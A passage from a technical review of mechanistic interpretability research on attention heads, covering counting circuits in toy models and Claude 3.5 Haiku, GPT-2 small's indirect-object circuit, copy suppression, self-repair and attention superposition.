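According to Zsámboki and colleagues, the constants exist because the heads also have to end the string. At the equals sign, the end marker must have a lower logit than the right answer, but one token later it must have the highest logit. The current token's embedding has almost no direct effect on the logits in this model, so the heads have to make this change. In a typical head, the order of the logits for 4, 5 and the end marker stays about the same, but the end marker's logit rises relative to the other two once the current token is a 4 or 5.

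The evidence for this explanation is indirect. Ending the string is easy, since in five models 46% of the heads did it perfectly alone, using the trained output layer. The paper doesn't include a model trained only to choose between 4 and 5, which would show whether the biases disappear without the second task. They might not, because the training loss depends only on the sum of the heads' outputs. If one head adds 4 and another subtracts 4, the constants cancel, so there is little training pressure to remove either one, with or without the second task.

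### Why some heads succeed and others fail

At the equals sign, the ratio between the weights a head gives two tokens is the same for every string. Two of these ratios, 0 to 1 and 0 to 2, largely predict whether a head succeeds. The seven successful heads gave a 0 between 0.93 and 1.26 times the weight of a 1, and at least 15 times the weight of a 2.

A head can fail by strongly preferring one of the digits it should compare. One failed head gave a 0 about 4,900 times the weight of a 1. Leaving out the 2s, between 0.015% and 0.027% of its attention falls on 1s in every test string. For a head with equal weights, the range is 43% to 57%. The classes are still separable in exact arithmetic, but the failed head's outputs for them are nearly identical.

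Attention to the 2s also does harm, because their number varies and doesn't affect the answer. But a head can still be accurate despite it, as the head with 96% separation accuracy gave a 2 more weight than a 0. This is possible because the value vectors of 0, 1 and 2 can form a triangle in two dimensions. Ignoring the small fixed contributions of other tokens, all strings with equally many 0s and 1s lie on a line through the corner for 2. Adding 2s moves the output towards that corner without crossing the line.

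To test the role of attention, Zsámboki and colleagues changed only the attention weights at the equals sign. When the 2s received no attention and the ratio of the weights on 0s and 1s was between 0.1 and 10, all the heads separated the classes almost perfectly, including those that had failed before. The failed heads' OV circuits were therefore good enough, and the heads had failed because of where they attended. With equal weights on 0s and 1s, accuracy rose as the 2s received less attention.

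Some of the failed heads also seem to divide the work. Heads 2 and 13 (numbered from 0) gave very little attention to 1s, and heads 4 and 7 gave very little to 0s. Alone, these four had separation accuracies between 49% and 65%. All four pairs with one head from each group reached 78–86%, while heads 2 and 13 together reached only 56%, and heads 4 and 7 only 49%. One group may compare 0s with 2s and the other 1s with 2s, which would let a mixed pair compare 0s with 1s. But each successful head does better alone than these pairs, and Zsámboki and colleagues found few pairs that did better than the better of their two heads.

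For the comparison itself, the heads mostly repeat the work. Zsámboki and colleagues found further evidence by averaging the heads' separation accuracies, weighting each by the size of the head's influence on the choice between 4 and 5. Across checkpoints from four training runs, this weighted average had a correlation of 0.72 with the model's accuracy. Such a correlation is expected if the heads act as an ensemble, but it could also arise because training improves both measures.

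### What the extra heads are good for

A smaller model can also work, as expected if the successful heads repeat one another, but training reaches the solution less reliably. The table shows how often a one-dimensional head trained alone reached a given separation accuracy.

| Dimensions of the stream | At least 98% | Perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 74% | 17% |
| 4 | 22% | 1% |
| 2 | 9.7% | 1.7% |
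| 1 | 0.6% | 0% |

Heads did not help one another learn. With a two-dimensional stream, only 2% of heads trained in groups of 64 reached 98%, compared with 9.7% of those trained alone. But a model with more heads is still more likely to contain a successful one. If each of 64 heads independently had a 2% chance of success, 73% of models would have at least one. In the paper's sample, 1.3% of randomly initialized heads separated the classes perfectly before any training. In a model with many heads, repetition may therefore be a by-product of making training reliable.

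### Counting exactly with one head

A softmax head's output reflects only proportions, so counting the copies of a token is harder for it than comparing two counts. *Counting in Small Transformers* (Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová, 2024) studied this problem with strings such as "A B D D B B", for which the model must output each token's count, "1 3 2 2 3 3". The models in the main experiments each had a single head, so they could split the work only between that head and the MLP.

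In relation-based counting, the head compares the current token with all the others, and the MLP needs only one neuron. With softmax attention, this requires a marker at the start of the string to take up the remaining attention. If the marker has the same weight as each copy of the current token, it gets a half, a third or a quarter of the attention for one, two or three copies, and a neuron can compute the count from that share. The best trained model with two neurons reached 99.9% accuracy. Its attention to the marker also indicated the count, although the head attended more to tokens that differed from the current one than to copies of it.

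In inventory-based counting, the attention layer only averages the tokens, and the MLP has a neuron for every token in the vocabulary. With 32 possible tokens and no marker, softmax models came close to 100% accuracy only when they had more than 32 neurons and more than 32 embedding dimensions. Most of the computation for the same task can therefore happen in either the attention layer or the MLP, depending on the architecture. Behrens and colleagues did not test whether several heads would repeat the comparison.

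Heads can also divide a counting task into successive steps. In *Contextual Counting* (Golkar, Bietti and colleagues, 2024), a model must count the 1s inside each of four bracketed regions in a sequence of 512 tokens. The model has one head in its encoder, which reads the sequence, and one in its decoder, which produces the answers. In the best model, the encoder head at each 1 attends only to the brackets before it, and this labels the 1 with its region. The decoder head then attends to the 1s in the requested region and to an opening marker. It needs the labels to pick out the right 1s, so the heads split the work by acting in sequence rather than by producing outputs that the model adds together.

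This division doesn't depend on position encodings. The most accurate model had none, and the best models with rotary embeddings used the same circuit. But models with rotary embeddings learned it more often.

The decoder head illustrates why one head has trouble counting precisely over a wide range. If the marker has ten times the weight of a 1, its share of the attention falls by 2.4 percentage points from ten 1s to eleven, but by only 0.3 points from 50 to 51. The trained model also spread its probabilities over a wider range of answers as the count grew.

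Adding a head does not always add a new function. For five-digit addition, *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) reports that three heads had distinct attention patterns, but two of the patterns in a four-head model overlapped perfectly. Ablating either overlapping head still raised the loss. As in Count01, this doesn't prove that the two heads write different information, since removing one of two identical contributions also changes the total.

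### How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters

Lines in emails, source code and court rulings often have a fixed maximum width. To predict where such a line breaks, a language model has to know how many characters the line already contains, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's production model Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. They wrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability.

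The count comes mainly from attention heads in the first two layers, which affect it about four times as much as the MLPs do. The token embeddings already contain information about each token's length. Each main counting head in the first layer attends to the last newline while the line is short, and later shifts its attention to recent tokens. Gurnee and colleagues describe one such head in detail:

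1. For about the first four tokens, it attends to the newline. It then writes that the line has 5 to 20 characters and suppresses estimates of 30 to 80.
2. As the line gets longer, it spreads its attention over the last four to eight tokens. While the newline still has some of the attention, the output is a mixture of the estimates for a short and a longer line.
3. When the newline has no attention left, the head's default estimate is 40 characters, or about eight tokens of five characters each.
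4. It lowers this estimate if the tokens it attends to are short and raises it if they are long.

Beyond that point, the head's output doesn't indicate how much longer the line has become. Other heads keep attending to the newline for a different number of tokens, so their outputs change at different stages of the line. In the following invented example, three heads each shift their attention gradually away from the newline over a different stretch of eight tokens.

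| Attention on the newline after | 4 tokens | 12 tokens | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Head B | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Head C | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Head A can't distinguish 12 tokens from 20, and head C can't distinguish 4 from 12, but the three heads together can distinguish all of these lengths. In Haiku, the summed outputs of five first-layer heads predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect prediction). Eleven heads from the first two layers reached 0.97. The second-layer heads also use the first layer's estimate, so they can refine it.

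These heads split the work, although their basic method is the same. In principle, a single head could count: if every token after the newline received a fixed 2% of the attention and wrote its length in one direction, the head's output would grow with the character count for up to 50 tokens. But this output would represent the count as a single number. To keep neighbouring counts clearly apart, the vector for 150 characters would have to be far longer than the vector for one character, and the model's normalization steps would undo much of that difference.

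Several heads avoid this problem by writing in different directions. Each first-layer head's average output varies almost entirely along one line, but the sum of these outputs traces a curve that twists through about six dimensions. Neighbouring counts can then be far enough apart without very long vectors for high counts. Gurnee and colleagues do not report how accurately each head predicts the count alone, so the $R^2$ values don't show how much combining the heads improves the prediction.

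Two interventions confirmed that the model uses the joint result. Removing the dimensions that hold the count raised the loss substantially only when the next token was a newline. In a prompt whose last line had 42 characters, replacing the average activation for that count with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when the replacement changed only six dimensions.

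### How several heads detect the end of the line

The model must next compare the character count with the line width, which it stores at the newline tokens. Some later heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, make this comparison in their QK circuits. The current token's query contains the character count, and the newline's key contains the width. The QK circuit rotates one representation relative to the other, so a count matches a width slightly larger than itself. The head therefore attends strongly to the newline when only a few characters remain on the line.

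Before a boundary head's QK circuit rotates them, the directions for count and width are most similar when the two numbers are equal, and even then their cosine similarity is only about 0.25. After the rotation, the similarity reaches almost 1 when the count is a little below the width. A random head in the same layer shows almost no such pattern.

One boundary head is not enough because its response peaks at a certain distance from the end of the line. Distances on either side of the peak can produce the same output. One head in Haiku, for example, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 remaining characters. Two other heads in the same layer have different offsets, so the outputs of all three change most in different ranges:

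| Boundary head | Output changes most when the remaining characters number |
|---|---|
| Head 0 | 0–10 and 15–20 |
| Head 1 | 10–20 |
| Head 2 | 5–15 |

Each head's output again lies close to a single line, but the sum of the outputs traces a two-dimensional curve on which the distances are evenly spaced. After finding the first boundary head, the researchers predicted that this curve would require others, and then found them. This makes the explanation more convincing than if they had found all three heads first and then fitted an explanation to them.

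Within a layer, the boundary heads split the range of distances. This arrangement recurs in several layers, usually in sets of about three heads with similar offsets. Later features combine the remaining distance with the length of the likely next word to determine whether to break the line.

Removing the two dimensions that hold the remaining distance again had a large effect only before newlines, and changing the distance in those dimensions changed the model's prediction of a line break. These interventions alter the summed output, so they don't show what would happen if a single boundary head were missing, or whether a set of heads in another layer could replace it.

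Some heads that help measure line width normally attend from one newline to the previous one. In listings of code changes, they attend instead to "@@", which marks the start of a changed passage. In another test, Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into ordinary prose without changing the line length. The heads attended to it there as well, and the model no longer predicted the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings tested lowered the newline's probability only moderately from its original 0.79. A few, mostly strings common in code, lowered it sharply, and the drop tended to be larger for strings that drew more of the heads' attention.

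## How do heads support and oppose each other in trained language models?

In a pretrained model, one head can support or oppose another by writing to the same logits or by changing where a later head attends. GPT-2 small does both when it completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". This task, known as indirect object identification, requires the model to detect that "John" occurs twice and then predict the other name. In Adhikari's two-head model, the second head mostly raised the correct name's logit and lowered the wrong one's. GPT-2 small relies more on redirecting attention. Its earlier heads turn the later heads' attention away from "John", and the later heads then copy "Mary".

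### From the repeated name to the answer

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) built test sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names. Across 100,000 sentences, the right name's logit was higher than the wrong name's in 99.3% of cases, and the average lead was 3.56. The researchers worked backwards from the logits with path patching and found 26 heads in seven groups. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9, with heads and layers both numbered from 0.

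| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they mainly attend to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | The word after the first "John" | The first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | The second "John" | The first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | The second "John" | The word after the first "John" |
| Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | The final "to" | The second "John" |
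| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | The final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | The final "to" | "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Eight heads in layers 9–11 | The final "to" | Varies |

The groups act in sequence:

1. At the second "John", the duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John". The induction heads attend to the word after it, "went", which they can find because the previous-token heads have copied "John" forward to that position.
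2. Both groups write information about where the first "John" was into the stream at the second "John".
3. At "to", the inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy this information to the final position, where it becomes part of the name movers' queries.
4. The name movers therefore attend less to "John" and more to "Mary", and they raise the logit of the name they attend to.

The evidence is strongest for the last two steps. The name movers gave the right name 59% of their attention on average. To test whether they copy names, Wang and colleagues passed names through each head's OV circuit, as if the head attended only to that name. The name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. When the researchers replaced what the inhibition heads send to the name movers' queries, the name movers shifted some of their attention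 from "Mary" to the first "John".

If the model relies on detecting a repeated name, repeating the right name should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a middle sentence such as "Mary had a good day", so that both names occurred twice. The model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences. A middle sentence that mentioned John instead lowered the rate to 0.4%, so extra text alone doesn't explain the errors.

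### How the position and token signals combine

The inhibition heads could steer the name movers away from a particular name (a token signal) or a particular place in the text (a position signal). To separate the two, Wang and colleagues replaced the four heads' outputs with their outputs on altered sentences. Swapping the first two names inverts the position signal but keeps the token signal. Using unrelated names in the same places keeps the position signal and removes the useful token signal. The table gives the correct name's average lead.

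| Token signal | Position signal intact | Position signal inverted |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Inverted | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Position matters more. Inverting it alone is enough to make the model prefer "John", while inverting the token signal alone only halves the lead. Wang and colleagues summarize the table as

$$\text{lead} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

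where each $S$ is 1 for an intact signal and −1 for an inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 0 for an unrelated name. All six measured leads are somewhat higher than the formula predicts, by 0.28 on average. Adding a constant of that size would reduce the average error to 0.10.

The effects of the two signals nearly add up. Inverting the token signal lowers the logit difference by 1.78 when the position signal is intact and by 2.17 when the position signal is also inverted. The effects don't have to add up, because both signals pass through the softmax in the name movers. However, the table shows averages over many sentences, so the signals may interact more in individual ones.

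The position signal seems to be relative. Adding text before the sentence, which moves both mentions of "John" by the same distance, left the lead almost unchanged. The signal also seems to come from the duplicate-token and induction heads. Altering the position signal in these heads' outputs had at least 88% of the effect of altering it in the inhibition heads. Changing the repeated name in the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads, but not its position, had less than 8% of that effect.

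### Narrow channels between layers

A head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 dimensions, but it uses very few of them to send the position signal. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, split each head's OV matrix into 64 components, each of which reads one direction of the stream and writes one direction. They calculated from the weights how strongly each component feeds into a later head. One component of inhibition head 8.6 connected to name mover 9.9 far more strongly than the rest, at five standard deviations above the average. Duplicate-token head 3.0 connected to the inhibition heads mainly through two components.

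Removing the most strongly connected component from one inhibition head generally reduced the name mover's preference for the right name by 7–14%, though removing it from head 7.3 had little effect. Merullo and colleagues tested this channel more directly by replacing an inhibition head's output with a multiple of a single direction. A large multiple of one sign made the name mover avoid the first name in the sentence, and a large multiple of the other sign made it avoid the second, regardless of which name was repeated. The channel therefore carries something like "avoid the first name" rather than "avoid John". This explains the position signal but not the weaker token signal.

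Swapping the signals in these channels between similar sentences removed an average of 97.5% of the correct name's lead. The model switched to the other name in only 35% of cases, as one might expect if the average lead falls to about zero instead of reversing.

One direction can distinguish two names but not all the items in a longer list. Merullo and colleagues also tested prompts that list several objects, repeat all but one of them in a different order, and ask for the missing one. Changing one inhibition component could move the name mover's attention only to the first or last object, but changing three components from different inhibition heads could also move it to objects in between. Like the two one-dimensional heads in the pair task, each head supplies one coordinate, and the combined coordinates identify the item.

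Each item in the list has its own region in this three-dimensional space, but the regions become small and fragmented at around nine or ten items. Setting the three components to a suitable point for the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three objects. For eight objects, accuracy reached 51%, about what the unmodified model achieves with four. The point was chosen using the right answer's place in the list, so the result shows that the components can control the choice, but not that the model could make better use of them on its own.

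### Copy suppression in head 10.7

The negative name movers attend to "Mary" and lower its logit, even though "Mary" is the correct answer. One of them, head 10.7, does much the same in ordinary text. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) found that the head lowers the logit of a word that earlier layers predict by copying it from the text. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love" again. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love" and lowers its logit, which helps make "war" the top prediction.

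The head suppresses a token only if the model is already predicting it and it occurs earlier in the text. The query contains the prediction and the keys contain the earlier tokens, so the QK circuit can match them. McDougall and colleagues tested this by using each token's unembedding vector as the query, as if the model were predicting that token. For 95.7% of the vocabulary, the head's attention score was highest for the same token. The OV circuit then suppresses the token the head attends to. For 84.7% of tokens, attending to the token puts its logit among the ten that fall most.

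Head 10.7 is therefore more selective in what it suppresses than the two heads in the small model that learned repeated letters, which lowered the logits of recent letters whether or not anything was predicting them. It can respond to predictions because it is in a later layer than the heads that make them.

Lowering the logit of a right answer can still reduce the average loss, as in the earlier example where one head subtracted from the logit of "mind". If copying makes the model too confident that a word will be repeated, suppression removes more loss in total when the word doesn't come next than it adds when the word does. In sentences about Mary and John, the copied name is nearly always right, so researchers who test only these sentences see the harm of suppression but not the benefit.

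Measurements on web text are consistent with this explanation. Most heads make GPT-2 small more overconfident, but head 10.7 makes it less so. Its direct effect on the logits is large enough to determine whether the model is overconfident or underconfident. The head helps on average, though it harms almost as many individual predictions as it improves.

To measure how much of 10.7's behaviour copy suppression explains, McDougall and colleagues removed everything else the head does. They kept its effect only for the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and only the part that lowered each token's own logit. They then used KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, to compare two changes in the model's predictions:

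$$\text{share explained} = 1 - \frac{\text{change when only copy suppression remains}}{\text{change when the head's direct effect is mean-ablated}}$$

The result was 76.9%, but this figure depends on the measure. Copy suppression explained 82% of the head's net effect on the loss, and only 45% when rises and falls could not offset each other. The test is also not very specific to copy suppression. Many other late heads kept more than half of their effect when the researchers applied only one of the two restrictions, though head 10.7 had the highest score in the full test.

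It is less clear why such heads form. They might reduce overconfidence, or they might correct earlier heads that copy too readily. They might also offset a side effect of using the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, but some models without this shared matrix also have them. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) provides some indirect evidence for the second theory. It studies a period in training when models do worse than chance, and attributes the poor performance to heads that copy the repeated name before suppression has developed. We would expect this order if suppression develops to correct copying, but it doesn't establish that copying causes suppression.

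### What happens when a head is removed

Removing all three name movers lowered the correct name's lead by only 5%. Wang and colleagues found that other heads changed their contributions, and they called the eight most influential ones backup name movers. Four of these behaved much like ordinary name movers even before the removal, and two copied both names about equally. The negative name movers also subtracted less, and head 10.7 began to help the correct name slightly.

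The backup heads and the negative heads produce this self-repair in opposite ways. When the name movers predict "Mary", the backup heads attend less to "Mary" and so contribute little, while the negative heads attend more to it and lower its logit. Without the name movers, the backup heads copy "Mary" more and the negative heads suppress it less, and both changes raise its logit.

McDougall and colleagues compared each later component's contribution to the lead before and after the removal. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for 39% of the total compensation, almost all of it through copy suppression. It is less certain what the backup heads respond to. Removing the direction for "Mary" from the name movers' output hardly affected most of them, so those heads must rely on other information in that output.

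Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect in general text. They replaced one head's output at a time with its output on an unrelated text, then compared how much the correct token's logit changed with how much of the head's direct contribution was lost. For example, if the replacement removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the model has repaired 0.3.

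They found self-repair in several families of models, including Pythia and Llama. It was usually partial, but it varied widely between tokens and sometimes exceeded the original contribution. Wang and colleagues had suggested that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, might teach a model to compensate. But the Pythia models were trained without dropout, so self-repair doesn't depend on it.

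Part of the repair comes from the final LayerNorm. Removing a head often makes the residual stream shorter, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and the remaining contributions grow. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the removal, and the head's contribution $D$ disappears, the logit $\ell$ changes by

$$\left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\ell - \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

With invented values of $\ell = 15$, $D = 0.5$ and $S/S' = 1.02$, the logit falls by only 0.21, so a 2% change in the scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this figure as rough.

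Repair can look substantial in the right answer's raw logit even when the answer's lead over rival tokens has barely recovered. The same rescaling also raises the rivals' logits, so it does much less to restore the lead. If the lead is 3.56, a 2% increase adds only 0.07.

MLP neurons can have a similar effect to the negative heads. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the total falls by only 0.3, even if no other component replaces the head's contribution. In Llama-7B, a single neuron repaired at least 10% of one head's contribution in over 40% of the cases where that contribution was largest. In Pythia-160M, the neurons responsible differed greatly between texts.

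Rushing and Nanda found that the backup name movers copy names in general text even when nothing has been removed, so "backup" is also a misleading name if it suggests heads that work only when others fail. The backup heads also began to copy names when they received the stream that the ordinary name movers normally read. This may be because many heads can perform the same task and the first to do so reduces the signal for the others. That explanation wouldn't apply to every kind of head, since other heads did not seem to compensate for the removal of previous-token and induction heads.

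Self-repair also makes it hard to know when a list of heads is complete. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated all heads outside their 26 and still obtained 87% of the normal lead. A smaller set without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the normal lead, but it behaved much less like the full model when they removed further heads from both. Even the set of 26 failed their hardest test. Removing some combinations of heads from both the set and the full model made their leads differ by as much as 3.09, so the model must also use heads that are not on the list.

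### Four heads that copy the same letter

When GPT-2 small completes acronyms, several heads mainly reinforce one another. In *How does GPT-2 Predict Acronyms?*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) gave the model 800 invented phrases such as "The Wreck Vibe Zipper (WV", which should continue with "Z". The right letter scored 2.22 higher on average than the best wrong letter. To choose it, the model has to combine the words' initials with how much of the acronym is already written.

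When the researchers patched in activations from phrases with a different word in the relevant place, four heads mattered for all three letters of the acronym: 8.11, 9.9, 10.10 and 11.4. Head 8.11, for example, attends mostly from the end of the text to the initial that comes next in the acronym. They call the four heads letter movers because they raise the logit of the letter they attend to. This copying pattern is much clearer in the sum of the four OV circuits than in head 8.11 alone, which suggests the heads reinforce one another more consistently on the right letter than on wrong ones.

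The model can use two sources of information to predict the next letter of an acronym. Previous-token heads can copy information about one word's initial to the initial of the next word, so "Z" is marked as following "V". The "V" already written in the unfinished acronym provides the same information more directly. Changing the letters already written hurt performance more than changing the earlier words, so the model seems to rely mainly on the letters.

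Some of these heads also appear in the circuit for names, where head 9.9 is a name mover. Heads 2.2 and 4.11 are previous-token heads in both tasks. Head 10.10 is a backup head for names, but it copies letters even in the intact model. This supports Rushing and Nanda's view that backup heads do more than replace other heads.

The full acronym circuit has eight heads. Ablating all the other heads slightly improved the model's performance, so their combined effect was to make the model slightly worse at predicting the right letter on this task. Like head 10.7, they may still be useful on other texts.

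### Heads that support different sets of answers

The letter movers all copy the same letter. When Pythia-2.8b, a larger model than GPT-2, recalls a fact, its heads can instead support different sets of answers that all include the right one, as in the earlier Colosseum example.

Chughtai and colleagues count MLPs and three kinds of head as separate mechanisms, and argue that the sum of their contributions is more robust than any single one. Suppose three heads each add 2 to Italy's score and 2 to the score of a different rival. Italy then has 6 and each rival has 2. If one head is removed, Italy still leads by 2. If there were only two heads, removing one would leave Italy tied with a rival. Unlike self-repair, this robustness doesn't require the remaining heads to change their outputs.

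Mechanisms can also support different answers, for example when a statement in the prompt contradicts a fact the model has learned. *Competition of Mechanisms*, by Ortu, Jin and colleagues, traces how one mechanism comes to dominate the prediction in such cases.

The additive account comes from a small set of facts. More recently, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg searched Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 8B for the smallest sets of layers sufficient to retrieve a fact (*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*). They found that these sets often skip layers and that retrieval is redundant. This is compatible with several contributions adding up, but the study patched whole layers, so it doesn't test whether separate heads support overlapping sets of answers.

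### Larger and newer models

The name circuit carries over only partly to other models. Pythia-160M, which is similar in size to GPT-2 small, also has inhibition heads, name movers and a negative name mover, according to a 2024 analysis summarized in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). Some of its suppressing heads lower the right name's score, while others help with the task by lowering the wrong name's score. In GPT-2 medium, Wang and colleagues again found that only a few heads directly affect the answer, but not all of these attend to the two names.

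Copy suppression is more widespread, although individual heads seem to do it more weakly in larger models. McDougall and colleagues found copy suppression heads in models with up to about six billion parameters. In Llama-2 7B and 13B, each such head had a much smaller effect, possibly because larger models spread copy suppression over more heads. On the name task, the heads' direct effects in these two models were even smaller, and there was no clear division between name movers and negative name movers, so the models may solve the task differently.

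Newer work often uses the original circuit as a reference without testing it again. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, bases its model of the task on the formula for position and token signals. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small gets 79.7% of the paper's name prompts right, compared with 99.3% in the original study. The two figures may measure different things, because the original study only compared the logits of the two names. The right name's average probability in that study was 49%, so other words could sometimes have ranked above both names.

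Nobody seems to have traced a comparable circuit for names, head by head, in a current large model. Research on how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks shows that heads in a production model can combine their outputs in an interpretable way, but that task requires measuring a distance rather than copying one name and suppressing another.

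## Are single functions spread over many heads, and can they be separated?

If attention superposition occurs, several heads should share one function, and each of those heads should also take part in other functions. Heads that simply divide a task among themselves can look similar. For example, the three boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku jointly measure the distance to the end of a line, but each covers its own range, and there is no evidence that the layer has more functions than heads.

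Whether functions spread over several heads can be separated depends on whether they outnumber the heads. Suppose one head writes three quarters of function F's output and a quarter of function G's, and a second head writes the rest. Neither head matches a function, but 1.5 times the first head's output minus 0.5 times the second's equals F's output. If a third function uses the same two heads, in general no fixed weighting of the two outputs can isolate each of the three. The layer can still work well if the functions are rarely needed at the same time. Neither the two-head skip-trigram model nor Greenspan and Wynroe's pair model clearly meets this condition.

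Some heads in language models appear to take part in several functions. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) give the example of successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also complete acronyms and copy tokens. They also cite an attempt to interpret every head in GPT-2, which failed for more than 90% of them. Neither observation is strong evidence for superposition, because a head could perform several functions without help from other heads, and a head can be hard to interpret for many reasons.

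### Five functions in two heads

In January 2024, Anthropic built a toy model in which the functions outnumber the heads by design. The setup has five "true" attention functions, each with its own attention pattern $A_k$ and OV matrix $W_k$. The OV matrices are random but fixed, while the patterns and the residual stream $X$ are random for every sample. The patterns and OV matrices are sparse (most of their entries are zero). The target is the sum of the five functions' outputs, with negative values set to zero (ReLU).

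The trained model has only two heads. It learns a matrix $M$ with two rows and five columns, which mixes the five patterns into two and the five OV matrices into two. If $m_k$ is the column of $M$ for function $k$, the model's output before the ReLU is

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{l} (m_k \cdot m_l)\, A_k X W_l$$

The terms with $k = l$ are correct. In the other terms, the model gathers information from where one function attends but processes it with another function's OV matrix. These errors would vanish if the five columns were all at right angles to each other, but a plane can contain only two such directions.

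Each column is a point in the plane, so Anthropic could plot them. It found the geometry "strongly reminiscent" of the one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, where five features in two dimensions can form a regular pentagon. If five columns of length 1 form a pentagon, each function has a coefficient of 1 with itself, 0.31 with each of its two neighbours and −0.81 with each of the other two. If only function 1 has anything to attend to, the output contains the right answer plus four errors, two with a coefficient of 0.31 and two with a coefficient of −0.81.

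Superposition mostly disappeared when the OV matrices were dense. A likely reason is that every error then affects every output, whereas a sparse OV matrix reads and writes only a few dimensions, so many of the error terms are zero or small.

The toy model receives the five attention patterns ready-made and can mix them with negative weights. A real head has to produce its pattern with a QK circuit and a softmax, which can't give a token negative attention. The toy model therefore shows that training can favour superposition when such mixtures are available, but it doesn't show that real heads can form them.

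### Giving each feature its own mixture of heads

In 2025, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, looked for similar mixtures in a language model with 18 layers. Their main tool, the multi-token transcoder, is a second network that learns to reproduce one layer's output as a sum of many simple features. Each feature works in three steps:

1. An encoder reads the residual stream at every position and computes how active the feature is there. Training pushes most of these activations to zero.
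2. The feature moves its activations between positions with its own linear combination of the original heads' attention patterns. It can also use an identity pattern, which leaves the activation where it is.
3. A decoder writes the result to the stream in one fixed direction.

If $a_f(i)$ is the activation of feature $f$ at position $i$ and $d_f$ is its output direction, the feature adds

$$d_f \sum_{i \le n} \Big( \sum_h \ell_{f,h}\, A_h(n,i) + \ell_{f,0}\, I(n,i) \Big)\, a_f(i)$$

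at position $n$, where $I(n,i)$ is 1 if $i = n$ and 0 otherwise. The numbers $\ell_{f,h}$ are the feature's head loadings. They can be negative, as in the toy model.

With 100,000 features, many attention patterns were easy to interpret. One feature attends to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Induction features rely mainly on heads already known to do induction. Other groups of features with similar loadings seem to track the current place in a sentence or predict delimiters such as brackets.

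Many features attend positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. If such a feature is equally active on both tokens, the two contributions cancel. The result is positive if the feature has just become active and negative if it has just stopped being active. Jermyn and colleagues compare this to edge detection in images, but they don't know what the model uses it for.

To test for superposition, they trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. This version usually needed two to four times as many features active at once to reach the same reconstruction error as the first. Its features also attended more often between tokens that seemed unrelated.

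This is good evidence that one head at a time is a poor description of the layer, but weaker evidence that functions outnumber heads. The restricted version is a special case of the full one, so we should expect some loss even without superposition. Mixtures would also do better if several heads each did the same job imprecisely, because averaging their patterns reduces the error.

The 100,000 features also don't correspond to 100,000 attention functions. Many induction features have almost identical loadings, so they may carry different information along the same route. Jermyn and colleagues grouped the features by their loadings to see whether the groups fell into two sizes, small for skip-trigrams and large for copying. Instead, group sizes followed a smooth power law, regardless of how many groups they chose. If functions have no natural boundaries, it is hard to say whether a layer has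 more functions than heads.

The researchers ask readers to treat all of this as preliminary results shared at a lab meeting, not as a mature paper. They consider the single-head comparison moderate evidence for superposition.

### Functions that span layers

The same team also looked for functions that span layers, using sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a vector as a sum of a few learned directions, called features. They trained one on the value vectors of the heads in layer 4, another on those in layer 10, and a third on both together. These two layers contained the model's clearest induction heads. At equal reconstruction error, the joint autoencoder needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined.

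If every feature occurred in both layers, we would expect a halving, because each feature would appear once in the joint autoencoder but twice across the separate ones. The result therefore suggests that the two layers handle much of the same information. We can't tell from it whether each layer does part of a function or both do all of it. The latter would be redundancy, like the heads in GPT-2 small that all copy the same letter of an acronym.

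### Can a local head and a global head share a function?

Gibson has argued that it isn't coherent to speak of superposition between heads with very different positional kernels, such as one that attends locally and one that attends to the whole text. If he is right, the kernels alone would rule out superposition between many pairs of heads. In GPT-2's first layer, for example, the local heads 3, 4 and 7 could not share a function with head 5, which attends almost uniformly.

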